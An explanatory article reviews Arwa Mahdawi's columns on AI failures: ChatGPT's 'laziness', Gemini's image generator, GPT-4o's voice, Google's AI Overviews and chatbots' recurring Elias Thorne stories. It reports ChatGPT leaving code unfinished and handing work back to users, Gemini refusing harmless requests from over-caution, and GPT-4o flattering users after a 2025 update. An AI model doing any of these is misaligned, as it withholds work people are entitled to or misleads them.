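# Arwa Mahdawi's Columns on Chatbot Failures and Botched AI Launches

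## Mahdawi's columns and the complaint that ChatGPT had become lazy

Arwa Mahdawi is a London-born Palestinian-British writer who lives in New York and writes a weekly column for the Guardian. The RSA's speaker profile, *Arwa Mahdawi*, describes the column as covering "everything from politics to pop culture". The profile lists a book on women and leadership, *Strong Female Lead*, and Rent-A-Minority, a satirical website that posed as an Uber for diversity. Mahdawi is also a brand strategist, according to The World's *Arwa Mahdawi*. That background may be why the technology columns focus so closely on how companies sell things.

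AI is one of many subjects in Mahdawi's columns. A press database's profile, *Arwa Mahdawi*, lists 26 Guardian columns from June to August 2026. Four of them touch on AI, while American politics takes up far more space. The AI columns are comic and sceptical. They tend to start from a product that has gone wrong, and some go on to accuse companies of releasing such products too soon. "What is going on with ChatGPT?", from January 2024, starts from a chatbot that had apparently stopped doing its job.

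### How a chatbot produces text

ChatGPT is a chatbot made by OpenAI, the company Sam Altman runs. It runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The model assigns a probability to every word, or piece of a word, that might follow the text so far. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

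A bare text predictor makes a poor assistant because it will continue a question with more questions as readily as with an answer. Developers therefore add post-training, further training that turns it into an assistant with particular habits and limits. Post-training influences the habits that ChatGPT's users complained about: how long its answers are, which requests it refuses, and whether it writes a whole program or only sketches one.

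A hallucination is a false statement that a model produces as if it were fact. In *ChatGPT Is a Blurry JPEG of the Web*, the programmer Willison passes on an analogy from the science fiction writer Ted Chiang. A JPEG file saves space by discarding part of a picture, and the computer guesses at the missing parts when it displays the image. A language model does something similar with its training text, and its guesses are as grammatical as the rest of its output, so a reader can't spot them by their style. *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’* (Nagpaul, 2024) describes one complaint from the "lazy" period that fits this definition. Users reported that the chatbot responded that it couldn't browse the internet, then browsed after they typed "yes you can". Most of the complaints, though, concerned missing work rather than false statements.

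### The complaint and OpenAI's answer

By November 2023, users were complaining that ChatGPT had become lazy. Semafor's *Has ChatGPT really gotten lazy*, published on November 30, describes a user who asked for roughly 50 lines of code and got a few examples to use as a template for writing the rest. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, posted that month that informal testing suggested the complaint might be true. According to the trade publication CIO Dive, Mollick thought the system could still do the tasks but kept handing them back to the user.

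Mahdawi's column relays the same complaints and adds that OpenAI could not explain the problem either. On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) posted from the official ChatGPT account, acknowledging feedback about GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of the chatbot, "getting lazier". The company wrote that it had not updated the model since 11 November, that the change "certainly isn't intentional" and that model behaviour can be unpredictable.

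In further posts quoted by CIO Dive, OpenAI wrote that training a chat model "is not a clean industrial process" and that two training runs on the same data can yield models that differ noticeably in personality, writing style and readiness to refuse. It added that a fault may affect only some prompts, which makes it hard to find. Semafor reported that two employees attributed at least part of the trouble to a known software bug. In a post quoted in TechSpot's *ChatGPT achieves the pinnacle of human intelligence, laziness, and developers are baffled*, another employee, Will Depue, wrote of "working on fixing a recent laziness issue" and attributed such oddities to the strain of supporting so many uses at once. The column does not mention the bug. Its claim that nobody knew what was going on fairly reflects OpenAI's official statements but is somewhat too strong as an account of what people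 inside the company were saying.

### The winter break hypothesis

The column's first theory is a joke that ChatGPT may have become conscious, had enough of menial tasks and started "quiet quitting" (doing the bare minimum at a job without resigning). The joke shows a problem with the word "lazy", which leads people to look for a motive when users had observed only shorter and less complete output.

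The winter break hypothesis sounds nearly as silly, but it deserves more attention because it has a mechanism. Chatbot companies often insert the current date into the system prompt, the hidden instructions that precede the user's message. The model learned from text written by people, who may write less or put more off in December, and it might imitate that pattern when given a December date. Someone replying to OpenAI's post of 8 December was already wondering whether language models get seasonal depression.

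Three days later Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, published a test of GPT-4 Turbo, the newest version of GPT-4. He sent it the same coding task repeatedly through OpenAI's interface for programmers, with a May date in the system prompt for half the requests and a December date for the other half. In the figures Willison (2023) reproduces, the answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, with 477 answers in each group. The December answers were about 5% shorter, and Lynch calculated that a gap that large would almost never arise by chance.

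Others who tried to repeat the result got conflicting results. Ian Arawjo, a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected that the lengths of ChatGPT's answers do not follow the bell-shaped distribution that Lynch's statistical test assumes. With a more suitable test, Arawjo found no difference between the months, according to DailyAI's *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?* The objection about the bell curve is weaker than it sounds, since averages of 477 answers roughly follow one even when the individual answers don't. Arawjo's failure to find the effect is more damaging to Lynch's claim. TechSpot noted that somebody had independently reproduced Lynch's result, but still called the evidence inconclusive. Matei Zaharia, a Berkeley computer scientist and chief technology officer of the data company Databricks, thought it possible that the training text from December was less detailed,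 but told CIO Dive that the difference was small and "could well just be due to chance".

Even if Lynch's gap was real, it would be a poor explanation of the complaint. Hardly anyone would notice an answer that was 5% shorter, and users were describing chatbots that left out most of the code. The complaints had also reached the press before December began. Lynch tested one task and two months, so the result might show only that GPT-4 Turbo reacted to a change in the wording of its prompt. Separating a holiday effect from a wording effect would have taken many tasks and all twelve months.

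In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran something close to that experiment on newer models. They gave nine models the same questions and changed only the date, using dates from 1 January to 31 December 2024. Accuracy differed between a model's best and worst dates by up to 6 percentage points on multiple-choice questions and up to 14 on mathematics problems, but the good and bad dates formed no pattern. On the multiple-choice tests, the typical correlation between the date and a model's accuracy was 0.02, which is practically zero. If models had absorbed a common winter slump from human writing, their scores should have fallen in the same weeks. Instead, any given date moved two models' scores in the same direction 51% of the time, about what chance would produce.

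Those figures measure accuracy, but the 2023 complaint was about short answers. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) compared six models under randomly chosen dates between 2024 and 2026. Switching from one ordinary date to another changed the length of an answer by 5% to 27% on average, depending on the model. This figure counts changes in either direction for each answer, so it is not directly comparable with Lynch's difference between two averages, but it does make a 5% gap between two dates look unremarkable. None of the ordinary dates the team scored reduced any model's accuracy by a statistically significant amount.

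One of their results slightly supports the hypothesis. For one small model in Meta's Llama family, January dates changed the output five times as much as a typical date did. However, a large change is not necessarily a lazier answer, and for two of the other models the year made more difference than the month. Neither team tested GPT-4 Turbo, so their results cannot establish what happened in December 2023. The results are still consistent with a weaker version of the theory, in which the hidden date affects a model's answers in ways unrelated to holidays.

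### A changed model or changed users

The column cites a more sober view from Catherine Breslin, an AI scientist, who suggests that either the model or its users had changed.

OpenAI's statement that it had not updated the model since 11 November doesn't rule out a change to the model as the cause of the complaints. The statement implies that OpenAI did update it around that date, and the test version of GPT-4 Turbo was labelled 1106, for 6 November. By the end of that month the complaints were in the news. A new model with a fault that took users two or three weeks to notice would produce this sequence, although the timing is only circumstantial evidence.

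Better evidence came from programmers, who could count the missing code. *Unified diffs make GPT-4 Turbo 3X less lazy* describes a test by the developer of Aider, a tool that uses language models to edit software. Each of the test's 89 tasks required the model to move a block of code within a large file. Lazy answers were easy to recognise because they contained a comment such as "…add logic here…" where the code should have been. With Aider's usual way of formatting edits, GPT-4 Turbo left such comments on 12 tasks. When the developer switched to a format that programs normally read, the number fell to 4. Folk remedies, such as telling the model that the user had no hands or would tip $2,000, made its scores worse.

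The laziness was measurable and depended heavily on how the request was made, but it is harder to say whether it was new. With the old format, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 scored slightly higher overall than GPT-4 Turbo, 26% against 20%, even though more than a quarter of the files were too large for the June version to handle. With the new format, GPT-4 Turbo scored slightly higher, 61% against 59%. These scores also count errors unrelated to laziness. They are consistent with OpenAI's description of a model that had got worse at finishing long jobs under some instructions, but they do not prove it.

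On 25 January 2024, after Mahdawi's column had appeared, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced a revised GPT-4 Turbo, "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness' where the model doesn't complete a task". On 4 February Altman posted that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy", as Nagpaul reported. By releasing a fix, OpenAI more or less conceded that the old model had been at fault. CDOTrends' *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Turbo Update Fixes Laziness Problem* pointed out that the announcement explained neither what had gone wrong nor what OpenAI had changed. Not everyone was convinced that the fix had worked. A post on the forum of the coding tool Cursor cited a rerun of Aider's test in which the revised model did worse than its predecessor.

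Breslin's explanation also remains relevant because users still have few ways to check it. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) put the same questions to chatbots every day for about a month from mid-September 2026. Each day it also asked Anthropic's Claude models for their knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training text ends. On six days one of them, Sonnet 5, gave a different cutoff from usual, wrote longer comments (82.5 on average against 71.0) and judged political reforms differently. According to the study, this suggests that a different model or configuration was running under the same name, and an ordinary user could have found out only by asking the chatbot about itself.

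There is much less evidence that users had changed. People who have grown used to a chatbot may give it harder work and then see it fail more often. This is plausible, and one reply to OpenAI's December post suggested it. But no one published a record of how requests had changed over those months, so the idea remains untested.

The column's last theory, a related one, is that ChatGPT had not declined at all and its users were coming down from an inflated idea of what it could do. Gartner, a research and consulting firm, uses the term "hype cycle" to describe how expectations of a new technology rise too high, collapse and then settle. ChatGPT was a little over a year old in January 2024. The theory may well explain why the complaints spread so fast and found such a ready audience. It is a weak explanation of the fault itself, because disappointed users would look the same whether or not the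 model had deteriorated. Inflated expectations could have amplified the complaint, but they cannot account for the 12 unfinished tasks in Aider's test, which must have come from something in the model.

### From a lazy chatbot to Altman's warning

Mahdawi finds no firm answer and ends the column on a larger worry. She recalls Altman's remark that AI development ought to slow down if models were improving in ways their makers did not fully understand. ChatGPT's makers did not understand it, though Mahdawi concedes that it may not have been improving.

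That concession matters, despite its light tone, because Altman's condition concerns unexplained gains in ability. If a model acquires an ability that nobody predicted, nobody has tested what it can do with that ability, and safeguards designed for a weaker system may fail. A chatbot that leaves out half the code doesn't pose that danger, but it is a nuisance, and an expensive one for businesses. James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, warned in CIO Dive that a model that suddenly becomes lazy can break any software built on top of it. Some of OpenAI's critics had ignored the distinction. One person replying to the December post claimed that Altman had promised to stop development if models behaved in ways the company didn't understand, and asked whether it would now stop.

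A sounder argument, close to the column's, starts from OpenAI's public statement that it could not fully predict what a training run would produce. If so, a new model could have surprising strengths as well as surprising weaknesses, and a harmless surprise is some evidence that a harmful one could also reach users. This supports closer testing before release, but it does not show that the condition for slowing down had been met. It would be odd to find evidence of that in an episode in which the product seemed to get worse.

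Mahdawi's 2024 column on the Apple Vision Pro, a headset that lays digital images over the wearer's view of the room, also moves from irritation to alarm. It opens by mocking an automated phone line, the kind of everyday machine that makes talk of all-powerful technology sound absurd. Mahdawi then tries the headset and admits to being both impressed and frightened by it. Readers can't learn much about the headset from the phone line's incompetence, or about the phone line from Mahdawi's fear of the headset. But the admission means the column can't simply mock the headset as another failure, since Mahdawi was frightened because it worked.

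## Product launches of 2024: Gemini's images, GPT-4o and AI Overviews

Mahdawi's column on GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, is about a product that worked, as is the Vision Pro piece. Two of Google's launches went wrong publicly that year, the Gemini image generator in February and AI Overviews in May, but Mahdawi does not appear to have written a column about either.

### Gemini's pictures of people

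Gemini is both Google's chatbot and the family of models behind it. For about three weeks in early 2024, the chatbot drew people on request. Then users posted the pictures it made when asked for America's founding fathers, Vikings, the Pope or German soldiers of 1943. The people in them were almost exclusively Black, Asian, First Nations or otherwise non-white, according to the Australian Academy of the Humanities' *Black Nazis, Asian Vikings & the white paranoia that haunts generative AI*.

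The fault came from an attempt to correct bias. An image generator learns from captioned pictures, and if most of the doctors in those pictures are white men, it will tend to draw a white man when somebody asks for a doctor. Developers can counter this with further training, or with software that adds a few words about diversity to the request before the image model receives it. Either method works well enough for "a doctor", who could be of any ethnicity. But a correction that ignores context treats "a German soldier in 1943" the same way, even though almost all such soldiers were white.

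Google said, in an explanation quoted by GZERO Media, that its tuning for variety had not accounted for requests where variety was plainly wrong. It also said the model had become far more cautious than intended and was refusing harmless requests. Google had paused the feature by 22 February, as Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch*. Early in March Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, admitted that the company had messed up, mostly because it had not tested thoroughly. This is plausible, because a tester who typed in a few historical subjects would have found the problem in minutes.

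Conservative critics blamed politics for Gemini's images. Liz Wolfe of the magazine Reason, quoted in The Week's *Is Google's new AI bot 'woke'?*, saw a "comically woke bias" and more proof that Google was an ideological echo chamber. The New York Times opinion piece *Should We Fear the Woke A.I* (2024) defended "woke A.I." as a technical description and also pointed to Gemini's written answers. Gemini would argue for being child-free but not for having a large family. It also refused requests for pictures of white people while accepting the same requests for other groups. The Australian Academy's article argued instead that commentators seized on technical errors to claim that Google was rewriting history.

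The soldiers are weak evidence of a political motive, because nobody who wanted to flatter minorities would put them in Nazi uniform. A correction for bias that ignored context explains them better, but it explains the refusals less well. General over-caution should have blocked pictures of white and Black people alike, and users reported that it didn't. This suggests that Google had worried more about offending one group than the other, and had chosen which biases to correct accordingly.

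### GPT-4o's flirtatious voice

OpenAI demonstrated GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. ChatGPT could already talk, but its older voice mode used three programs in sequence. One transcribed the user's speech, a language model wrote a reply, and a third read it aloud. The language model received only the words, so it couldn't detect the user's tone of voice and had little control over how its reply sounded. GPT-4o handled text, images and sound in a single model. It could react to a speaker's tone, laugh and stop when interrupted, and in the demonstration it also flirted.

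Mahdawi's "What's up with ChatGPT's new sexy persona?" praises the technology but mocks the flirtatious voice, whereas her January column was about a chatbot that had stopped doing its work. OpenAI chose the voices and trained the model's habits, and the flirting featured in the company's own event, so nobody could dismiss it as a rare failure that testers had missed. Mahdawi is criticizing OpenAI's taste, and her criticism would still apply if the product were perfectly reliable. Warmth did become a fault later, when a 2025 update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

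The GPT-4o launch went wrong for OpenAI over consent rather than engineering. In the 2013 film *Her*, Scarlett Johansson voices an AI companion that a man falls in love with. Altman asked Johansson to voice ChatGPT in September 2023, and she declined. According to a timeline in the forum post *Exactly how stupid was what OpenAI did to Scarlett Johansson?* (2024), he tried again two days before the demonstration, and OpenAI went ahead with a voice called Sky before she had answered. On launch day, Altman posted a single word, "her".

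Johansson called the voice "eerily similar" to her own, as Grantham-Philips (2024) reported in *Scarlett Johansson says she's 'shocked, angered and in disbelief'*. OpenAI said it would stop using the voice but denied any imitation. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), the company said that Sky was the natural voice of a different professional actress, whom it could not name for privacy reasons.

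The dates partly support OpenAI. ChatGPT had offered Sky as one of five voices since September 2023, the month Altman first approached Johansson, so the actress had probably recorded it before Johansson refused. But OpenAI could still have chosen the actress because she sounded like Johansson, and Altman's second request and his post strongly suggest that the company welcomed the resemblance.

### The glue and rock answers

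Google announced at its developer conference in May 2024 that everyone in the United States would get AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. Users soon found bad ones. According to Platformer's *Google's AI search setback*, one Overview suggested putting gasoline in spaghetti and another counted a Muslim among America's presidents. The two that became famous recommended putting glue on pizza and eating rocks every day.

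Unlike an ordinary chatbot answer, an Overview starts with a search. Google's ranking system finds pages that match the query, and a version of Gemini uses text from them to write a summary with links. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, compare the process to retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model writes from documents found by a search. The aim is to stop the model from relying on its memory of the training text.

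404 Media's *Google Is Paying Reddit $60 Million for Fucksmith* traced the glue to an 11-year-old joke on the discussion site Reddit, posted by a user called Fucksmith. The post was a good match for the search because it was about getting cheese to stick to pizza and offered a remedy. Gemini repeated the remedy as if it were a recipe, including the quantity, an eighth of a cup, and the advice that the glue should be non-toxic. 404 Media connected the blunder to the $60 million a year that Google pays for Reddit's content, but Google didn't need that deal to find a post that had been on the open web for a decade.

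The advice to eat rocks came from The Onion, a satirical newspaper. Molloy (2024), in *Google's AI-Generated Search Results Keep Citing The Onion*, describes an Overview in which geologists at UC Berkeley recommended "at least one small rock a day". The Onion had published the joke in 2021, and a company that makes geological software had republished it on its website. A reader of either page might have got the joke. The newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 argues that summaries of this kind break the relationship between reader and writer. The damage is easy to see here, because the Overviews repeated the advice without the username, the other replies or the newspaper's name.

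The rock answer was a hallucination in the broad sense, because it was false and Gemini stated it as fact. But Gemini had copied it from a joke, not invented it. A reader who follows the links can find a copied joke, but will find nothing to support an invented fact. Tying a model more closely to its sources reduces invention, but it would not have prevented the answer about putting glue on pizza, because the Overview already matched its source. Google needed a better way to choose sources, or to recognise when it had no good ones.

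### Google's reply

Google first told The Verge that many of the examples were "uncommon queries" and that others were doctored or impossible to reproduce. Today in Tabs' *Fracking The Web* countered that its writer had reproduced almost all the ones he had seen. About two weeks after the launch, Google gave a fuller account. It said that some screenshots were faked, including ones showing advice on smoking while pregnant and leaving dogs in cars, and that those Overviews had never appeared. It accepted that the glue and rock answers were real. Before the screenshots spread, Google wrote, practically no one had asked how many rocks to eat, and hardly any serious page discusses the question, a gap that search engineers call a data void.

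Google could reasonably defend the average Overview by pointing out that errors were rare, but this is a weak defence of its testing. It had tried the feature on samples of typical queries, in which odd questions are scarce, but a search engine that receives billions of queries a day gets odd ones all the time. Data voids were also where Google could most easily have avoided harm, by showing its links without a summary. Google more or less conceded this with its fixes, which included better detection of nonsensical queries, less use of satire and of posts by ordinary users, and new limits on when an Overview appears. On 12 June, in *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back*, Roytburg (2024) was still describing the glue as a persistent recommendation.

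Google reported finding a violation of its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million of the unique queries that produced an Overview. Those policies cover harmful or obscene material, so the figure does not measure how often Overviews were wrong. On accuracy, Google said only that Overviews were "on par" with featured snippets, the web page extracts it already displayed above its results, and it gave no percentage for either.

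### How accurate AI Overviews are now

Others have since supplied percentages, and AI Overviews has clearly improved. Katie Notopoulos, a journalist who had baked and eaten a glue pizza on Google's advice, admitted in Business Insider's *Google AI Overviews had the last laugh this year* (2025) that she now used Overviews all the time.

The best-known test of AI Overviews is one that Oumi, an AI company, ran for the New York Times. It used 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions with known answers. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Overviews gave the right answer 85% of the time in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. Over the same period, the share of right answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Oumi calculated that only 39%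 of the February Overviews were both correct and fully supported.

Google replied that the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains mistakes and does not resemble what people search for. The mistakes probably matter little, since Oumi points out that Gemini models score within about 3% of their usual result on a version that Google itself has checked. The complaint about realism is stronger. OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that at least one AI model had got wrong, so an error rate of 9% on them probably overstates the rate on ordinary questions. Oumi, which sells tools for building models that check claims, also calls any claim hallucinated if the sources don't support it, so its finding that a third of claims were hallucinated does not mean that a third were false.

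Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* concluded from the same test that tens of millions of answers an hour may be wrong. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and a 9% error rate would make about 51 million of those answers wrong. That assumes every search produces an Overview. Xu and colleagues ran 55,393 trending searches in March and April 2026 and got an Overview for 13.7% of them, though the share rose to 64.7% for searches phrased as questions. At the lower rate, the estimate falls to about 7 million an hour, which still assumes that Overviews are wrong as often on everyday searches as on tricky questions.

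Xu and colleagues also split their Overviews into 98,020 claims and had a language model compare each one with the cited pages. The pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. Most of these were claims that no cited page mentioned, while a cited page contradicted 2.7% of all claims. The team treats 11.0% as an upper limit because it did not read links to social media and because weather pages had often changed before its software reached them. The result differs from Oumi's partly because Oumi compared claims with the passages that Google's links highlighted, while Xu and colleagues used the whole page. Neither comparison can detect a bad source, so the rock answer would have passed both, since the page it cited did recommend eating rocks.

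Mistakes about health are more worrying than the advice about glue, because a sick person may not recognise them as wrong. A Guardian investigation in January 2026, summarised in Slashdot's *Google AI Overviews Put People at Risk of Harm*, found an Overview that advised people with pancreatic cancer to avoid high-fat foods, which experts said was the exact opposite of the right advice. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy. The newest and largest test of health answers dates from September 2026.

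For that test, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, gave Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, which has physician-written marking criteria for each question. Overviews appeared for 96.4% of them. A language model marked the Overviews, which earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and 21.6% for completeness. Most of the accuracy points they lost were for omissions. For 2,065 of the questions, the physicians had named a specific inaccurate or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the Overviews for those questions made at least one such claim. That is a bad result, but the rate doesn't apply to all health Overviews, because it covers only questions where physicians had foreseen a particular mistake. On questions that called for emergency care, 94.9% of the Overviews told the user to get help with appropriate urgency.

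The cited pages supported an estimated 56.7% of the statements that Agnoli and colleagues could check. For example, a parent's question about a child who had bumped their head produced an Overview with advice to keep the child awake, which was not in any of the cited pages. Xu and colleagues had found support for 94.8% of health claims, but their sample was only 74 Overviews for trending searches. The HealthBench questions average 44 words, far longer than a typical search, but Agnoli and colleagues' main findings held when they looked only at the shorter questions.

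Agnoli and colleagues' oddest result is that they found no relationship between how well sources supported an Overview and how accurate it was. Overviews that cited nothing scored about as well as the rest. Google wrote in 2024 that Overviews show only information that top web results back up, and if that were so, the better-supported ones should have been more accurate. One possible explanation for the result, which the study could not test, is that Gemini writes much of the answer from its training and finds links afterwards. If so, choosing better sources, the remedy for the glue and rocks answers, would do little to prevent today's errors.

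## Why chatbots kept writing about Elias Thorne

Mahdawi's June 2026 column is about chatbots giving many people much the same story. Someone who asks for a story may well get one about a man called Elias Thorne, who keeps a lighthouse or makes clocks. Each story may be perfectly readable, and since it is fiction, a fact-checker has nothing to correct, so the problem is visible only across many people's answers. Mahdawi then turns to model collapse, the decline in quality and variety of successive models trained on text written by earlier models, and predicts that output will keep getting worse.

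### From chatbot stories to Amazon bylines

The software engineer Daniel May spotted the name first, according to Gizmodo's *Why Do Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Someone Named Elias Thorne*. May typed "tell me a story" into several chatbots, including Grok, DeepSeek and Gemini, and often got stories about lighthouses, clockmakers or explorers. Google Trends showed no search interest in "Elias Thorne" until late 2025, then a sharp rise in early 2026.

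May also found the name on Amazon, as the author of alternative-medicine cancer handbooks, a guide to YouTube's algorithm, a book on Greek mythology and a psychological thriller. "No human writes all of those," May wrote. *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* (Cole, 2026), published by 404 Media, reports more uses of the name. On Amazon, Elias Thorne was also a cynical archaeologist in a fantasy series and a musician with albums of birdsong. A YouTube channel told the story of an 83-year-old Sergeant Major Elias Thorne. On a website full of AI-written articles, Elias Thorne was the richest man in Ohio and died with twelve dollars in his pocket.

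The books and videos are good evidence that people are publishing chatbot output with very little editing. Several people who each asked a chatbot for a pen name could easily have got the same one, so the shared name doesn't show that one seller is behind it all. The cancer handbooks are worrying because a sick reader might follow them. The books and videos can't explain where the habit began, since chatbots had to be writing about Elias Thorne before anyone could publish the results.

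### What the Cornell researchers counted

The column's main statistic comes from *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* by Hamilton and Mimno (2026), two information scientists at Cornell University. They gave four models five versions of a bare request, such as "Write a story" and "Tell me a story", and ran each version 1,000 times on each model, producing 20,000 stories and about 12.8 million words. They then looked for recurring first names, professions and places, and settled on a core of 11 words: Elias, Mara, Elara, keeper, baker, mayor, clockmaker, fisherman, librarian, conductor and lighthouse.

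"Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% of the stories, "keeper" in 48.1% and "Elias" in 26.5%. The count covered first names only, so the evidence for "Thorne" comes from May and Cole.

The local news report *Cornell study finds AI stories repeatedly return to lighthouses and Elias* (2026) states that 88.3% of the stories contained at least one of 11 names, places and professions, so a story with a baker and nothing else from the list counts. Mahdawi writes that 88.3% of the stories had the same 11 in common. Taken literally, this incorrectly means that each of those stories contained all 11, including a lighthouse, a baker, a mayor and a librarian.

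The paper's figures rule out the literal reading, that 88.3% of the stories contained all 11 words. "Fisherman" was the rarest of the words, at about 64 uses per million, or roughly 820 in all. Even if each use was in a different story, at most about 4% of the stories could have contained all 11 words. Claude never used "baker", "mayor" or "clockmaker", so none of its 5,000 stories had the full set. Mahdawi's slip is easy to understand, because the paper's summary states that "11 words occur in 88.3% of generated stories", which can be read either way.

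The correct figure is still high compared with human writing. Hamilton and Mimno also searched 272,600 stories that people had posted on Reddit's WritingPrompts forum. At most 1.4% of those stories contained any of the 11 words, based on adding up their counts for each word. The comparison somewhat favors the human writers, because the forum gives them a different premise each time, while the models got almost no direction.

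The summary also reports "little difference between models", which is true of the total but not of the individual words. These are the uses per million words for the three names and the lighthouse:

| Word | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPT-5.4 Mini | OLMo 7B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elias | 9 | 10,752 | 899 | 893 |
| Mara | 48 | under 1 | 10,718 | 85 |
| Elara | 3 | 153 | 110 | 6,626 |
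| Lighthouse | 9,012 | 3,868 | 1,328 | 1,959 |

Gemini, GPT, OLMo and Claude share a small set of recurring story elements but use them differently. Elias appears mostly in Gemini's stories, where about one word in every 93 is "Elias". GPT uses Mara more often, and OLMo uses Elara. Claude hardly uses any of the three names but mentions lighthouses more than twice as often as any other model.

### Where the lighthouse stories came from

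Hamilton and Mimno compared the models' stories with 2,700 contemporary novels, amateur fiction and the training data of OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI whose data outsiders can inspect. The names and the lighthouse were far rarer in all three than in the models' stories, which suggests that the models weren't simply copying a subject people often write about.

That leaves post-training, where the researchers did find lighthouse stories, some of them in data derived from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. But such stories were uncommon. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in OLMo's post-training data, or 3.9%, contained any of the 11 words. Any explanation has to show how this small minority of examples came to dominate the output.

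Hamilton and Mimno suggest that chatbots may have been left with fewer stories to imitate. Many of the stories in the post-training data use copyrighted characters, such as superheroes, or contain adult content, and developers train their models to avoid both. A gentle tale about a lighthouse keeper is one of the safe examples that remain.

This explanation is speculation, and it can't be enough by itself. If OLMo simply imitated whatever examples remained, it would have to ignore about 99.5% of the other stories for lighthouse stories to make up 88.3% of what was left. Copyright and adult content surely don't account for that many. The explanation also doesn't show why lighthouses became so common rather than equally inoffensive settings such as farms or railway stations.

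Something must therefore have amplified the lighthouse stories, and preference training is the best candidate. In this part of post-training, people or other models compare two answers to the same request, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like the preferred one. A familiar, tasteful story may repeatedly win these comparisons by a small margin. The Cornell paper reports that the core words appear in preference data that all current models have probably used.

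*The Challenge and Reward of Fair Play in Narrative* (2025), an earlier study of machine-written mysteries, supports the link with post-training. It also found that the stories used extremely similar names, and it connects this to a 2024 finding that models trained on human feedback rely on "anchors", stock phrases that recur across many stories and guide the rest of the text. Unlike a human novelist, who can settle the details early and revise later, a chatbot writes from the first word to the last, so a stock opening may help it stay coherent. If so, stock details such as the lighthouse would be harder to train away.

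Hamilton's other explanation is that models have been learning from each other. Developers generate much of their training data with existing models, including other companies' models. Hamilton told Cole that this began with GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT. It wrote the answers in WildChat, later models copied the style of those answers, and developers then used those models to write newer datasets.

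Common ancestry would explain why rival companies' models all tend to write about lighthouses. But Hamilton found "Elias" in only 166 of WildChat's million conversations, so copying alone would have left the name extremely rare. And if whole stories had passed from model to model, the name should appear in Claude's stories along with the lighthouse. It seems more likely that the models inherited similar material and that each company's post-training then amplified different parts of it. Only OLMo's data can be inspected, so this is a guess for the other three models. Retraining OLMo without the 3,053 stories would directly test how much they matter.

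### Mode collapse and model collapse

Mode collapse is the narrowing of a model's output to a few favoured answers when many would do. Suppose a model chooses its hero's name from ten equally likely options. The people rating its stories slightly prefer Elias, and each round of training doubles that name's weight relative to the others. The model picks Elias 18% of the time after one round (2 chances in 11), 78% after five and 99% after ten. This happens even though the raters never asked for the same name every time, and each story may still be good.

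Model collapse requires a chain of models, each trained on the previous one's output. Suppose people have written 100 stories, one of them set on a submarine. A model learns from them perfectly and writes 100 new stories, each with a 1% chance of a submarine. There is a 37% chance that none of the new stories has one. If that happens and the next model learns only from the new stories, submarines will be missing from its training data and from that of every later model. After five generations, the chance that submarines have vanished is over 70%. Rare things disappear first, and each model learns the previous model's errors as facts.

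The Cornell evidence shows mode collapse, and May likewise described the name Elias Thorne as "mode-collapsed". It can't show model collapse, which is a decline over generations, because Hamilton and Mimno tested four models only once each. Model collapse also tends to make rare material disappear, but Elias was rare in the training data and became common in the output.

Mahdawi is not the only writer to confuse model collapse with mode collapse. *AI Is Obsessed With A Lighthouse Keeper Called Elias Thorne*, by Taub, describes models training on their own published stories, which is how model collapse happens, but calls it mode collapse. The two are easy to confuse in Hamilton's account of WildChat, which does involve models learning from other models' text. Mahdawi therefore has some basis for bringing up model collapse, but the lighthouse stories are poor evidence for it.

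### Training models on their predecessors' text

Model collapse does happen in the laboratory. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles and had it write a new set of texts. They trained the next model on those texts and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church architecture produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. The decline was much milder when the team kept a tenth of the original articles in the training data.

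The main objection is that no developer works like this, since human writing remains available when a new model comes out. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that errors kept growing when each generation's text replaced the previous data, but stopped growing when it was added to the human data and all the text generated since. They proved this for a simple statistical model and saw the same pattern in language models that wrote children's stories. In the submarine example, the original 100 stories would stay in every training set, so no generation would lose the submarine for good.

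Two papers from 2025 complicated that reassurance without overturning it. *Strong Model Collapse*, by Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, showed mathematically, again in a simplified setting, that a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. The earlier result can still hold, because errors can stop growing but settle at a higher level than they would with clean data. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, found eight definitions of model collapse in the research and argued that the most catastrophic forecasts depend on unrealistic conditions, such as throwing away the human data.

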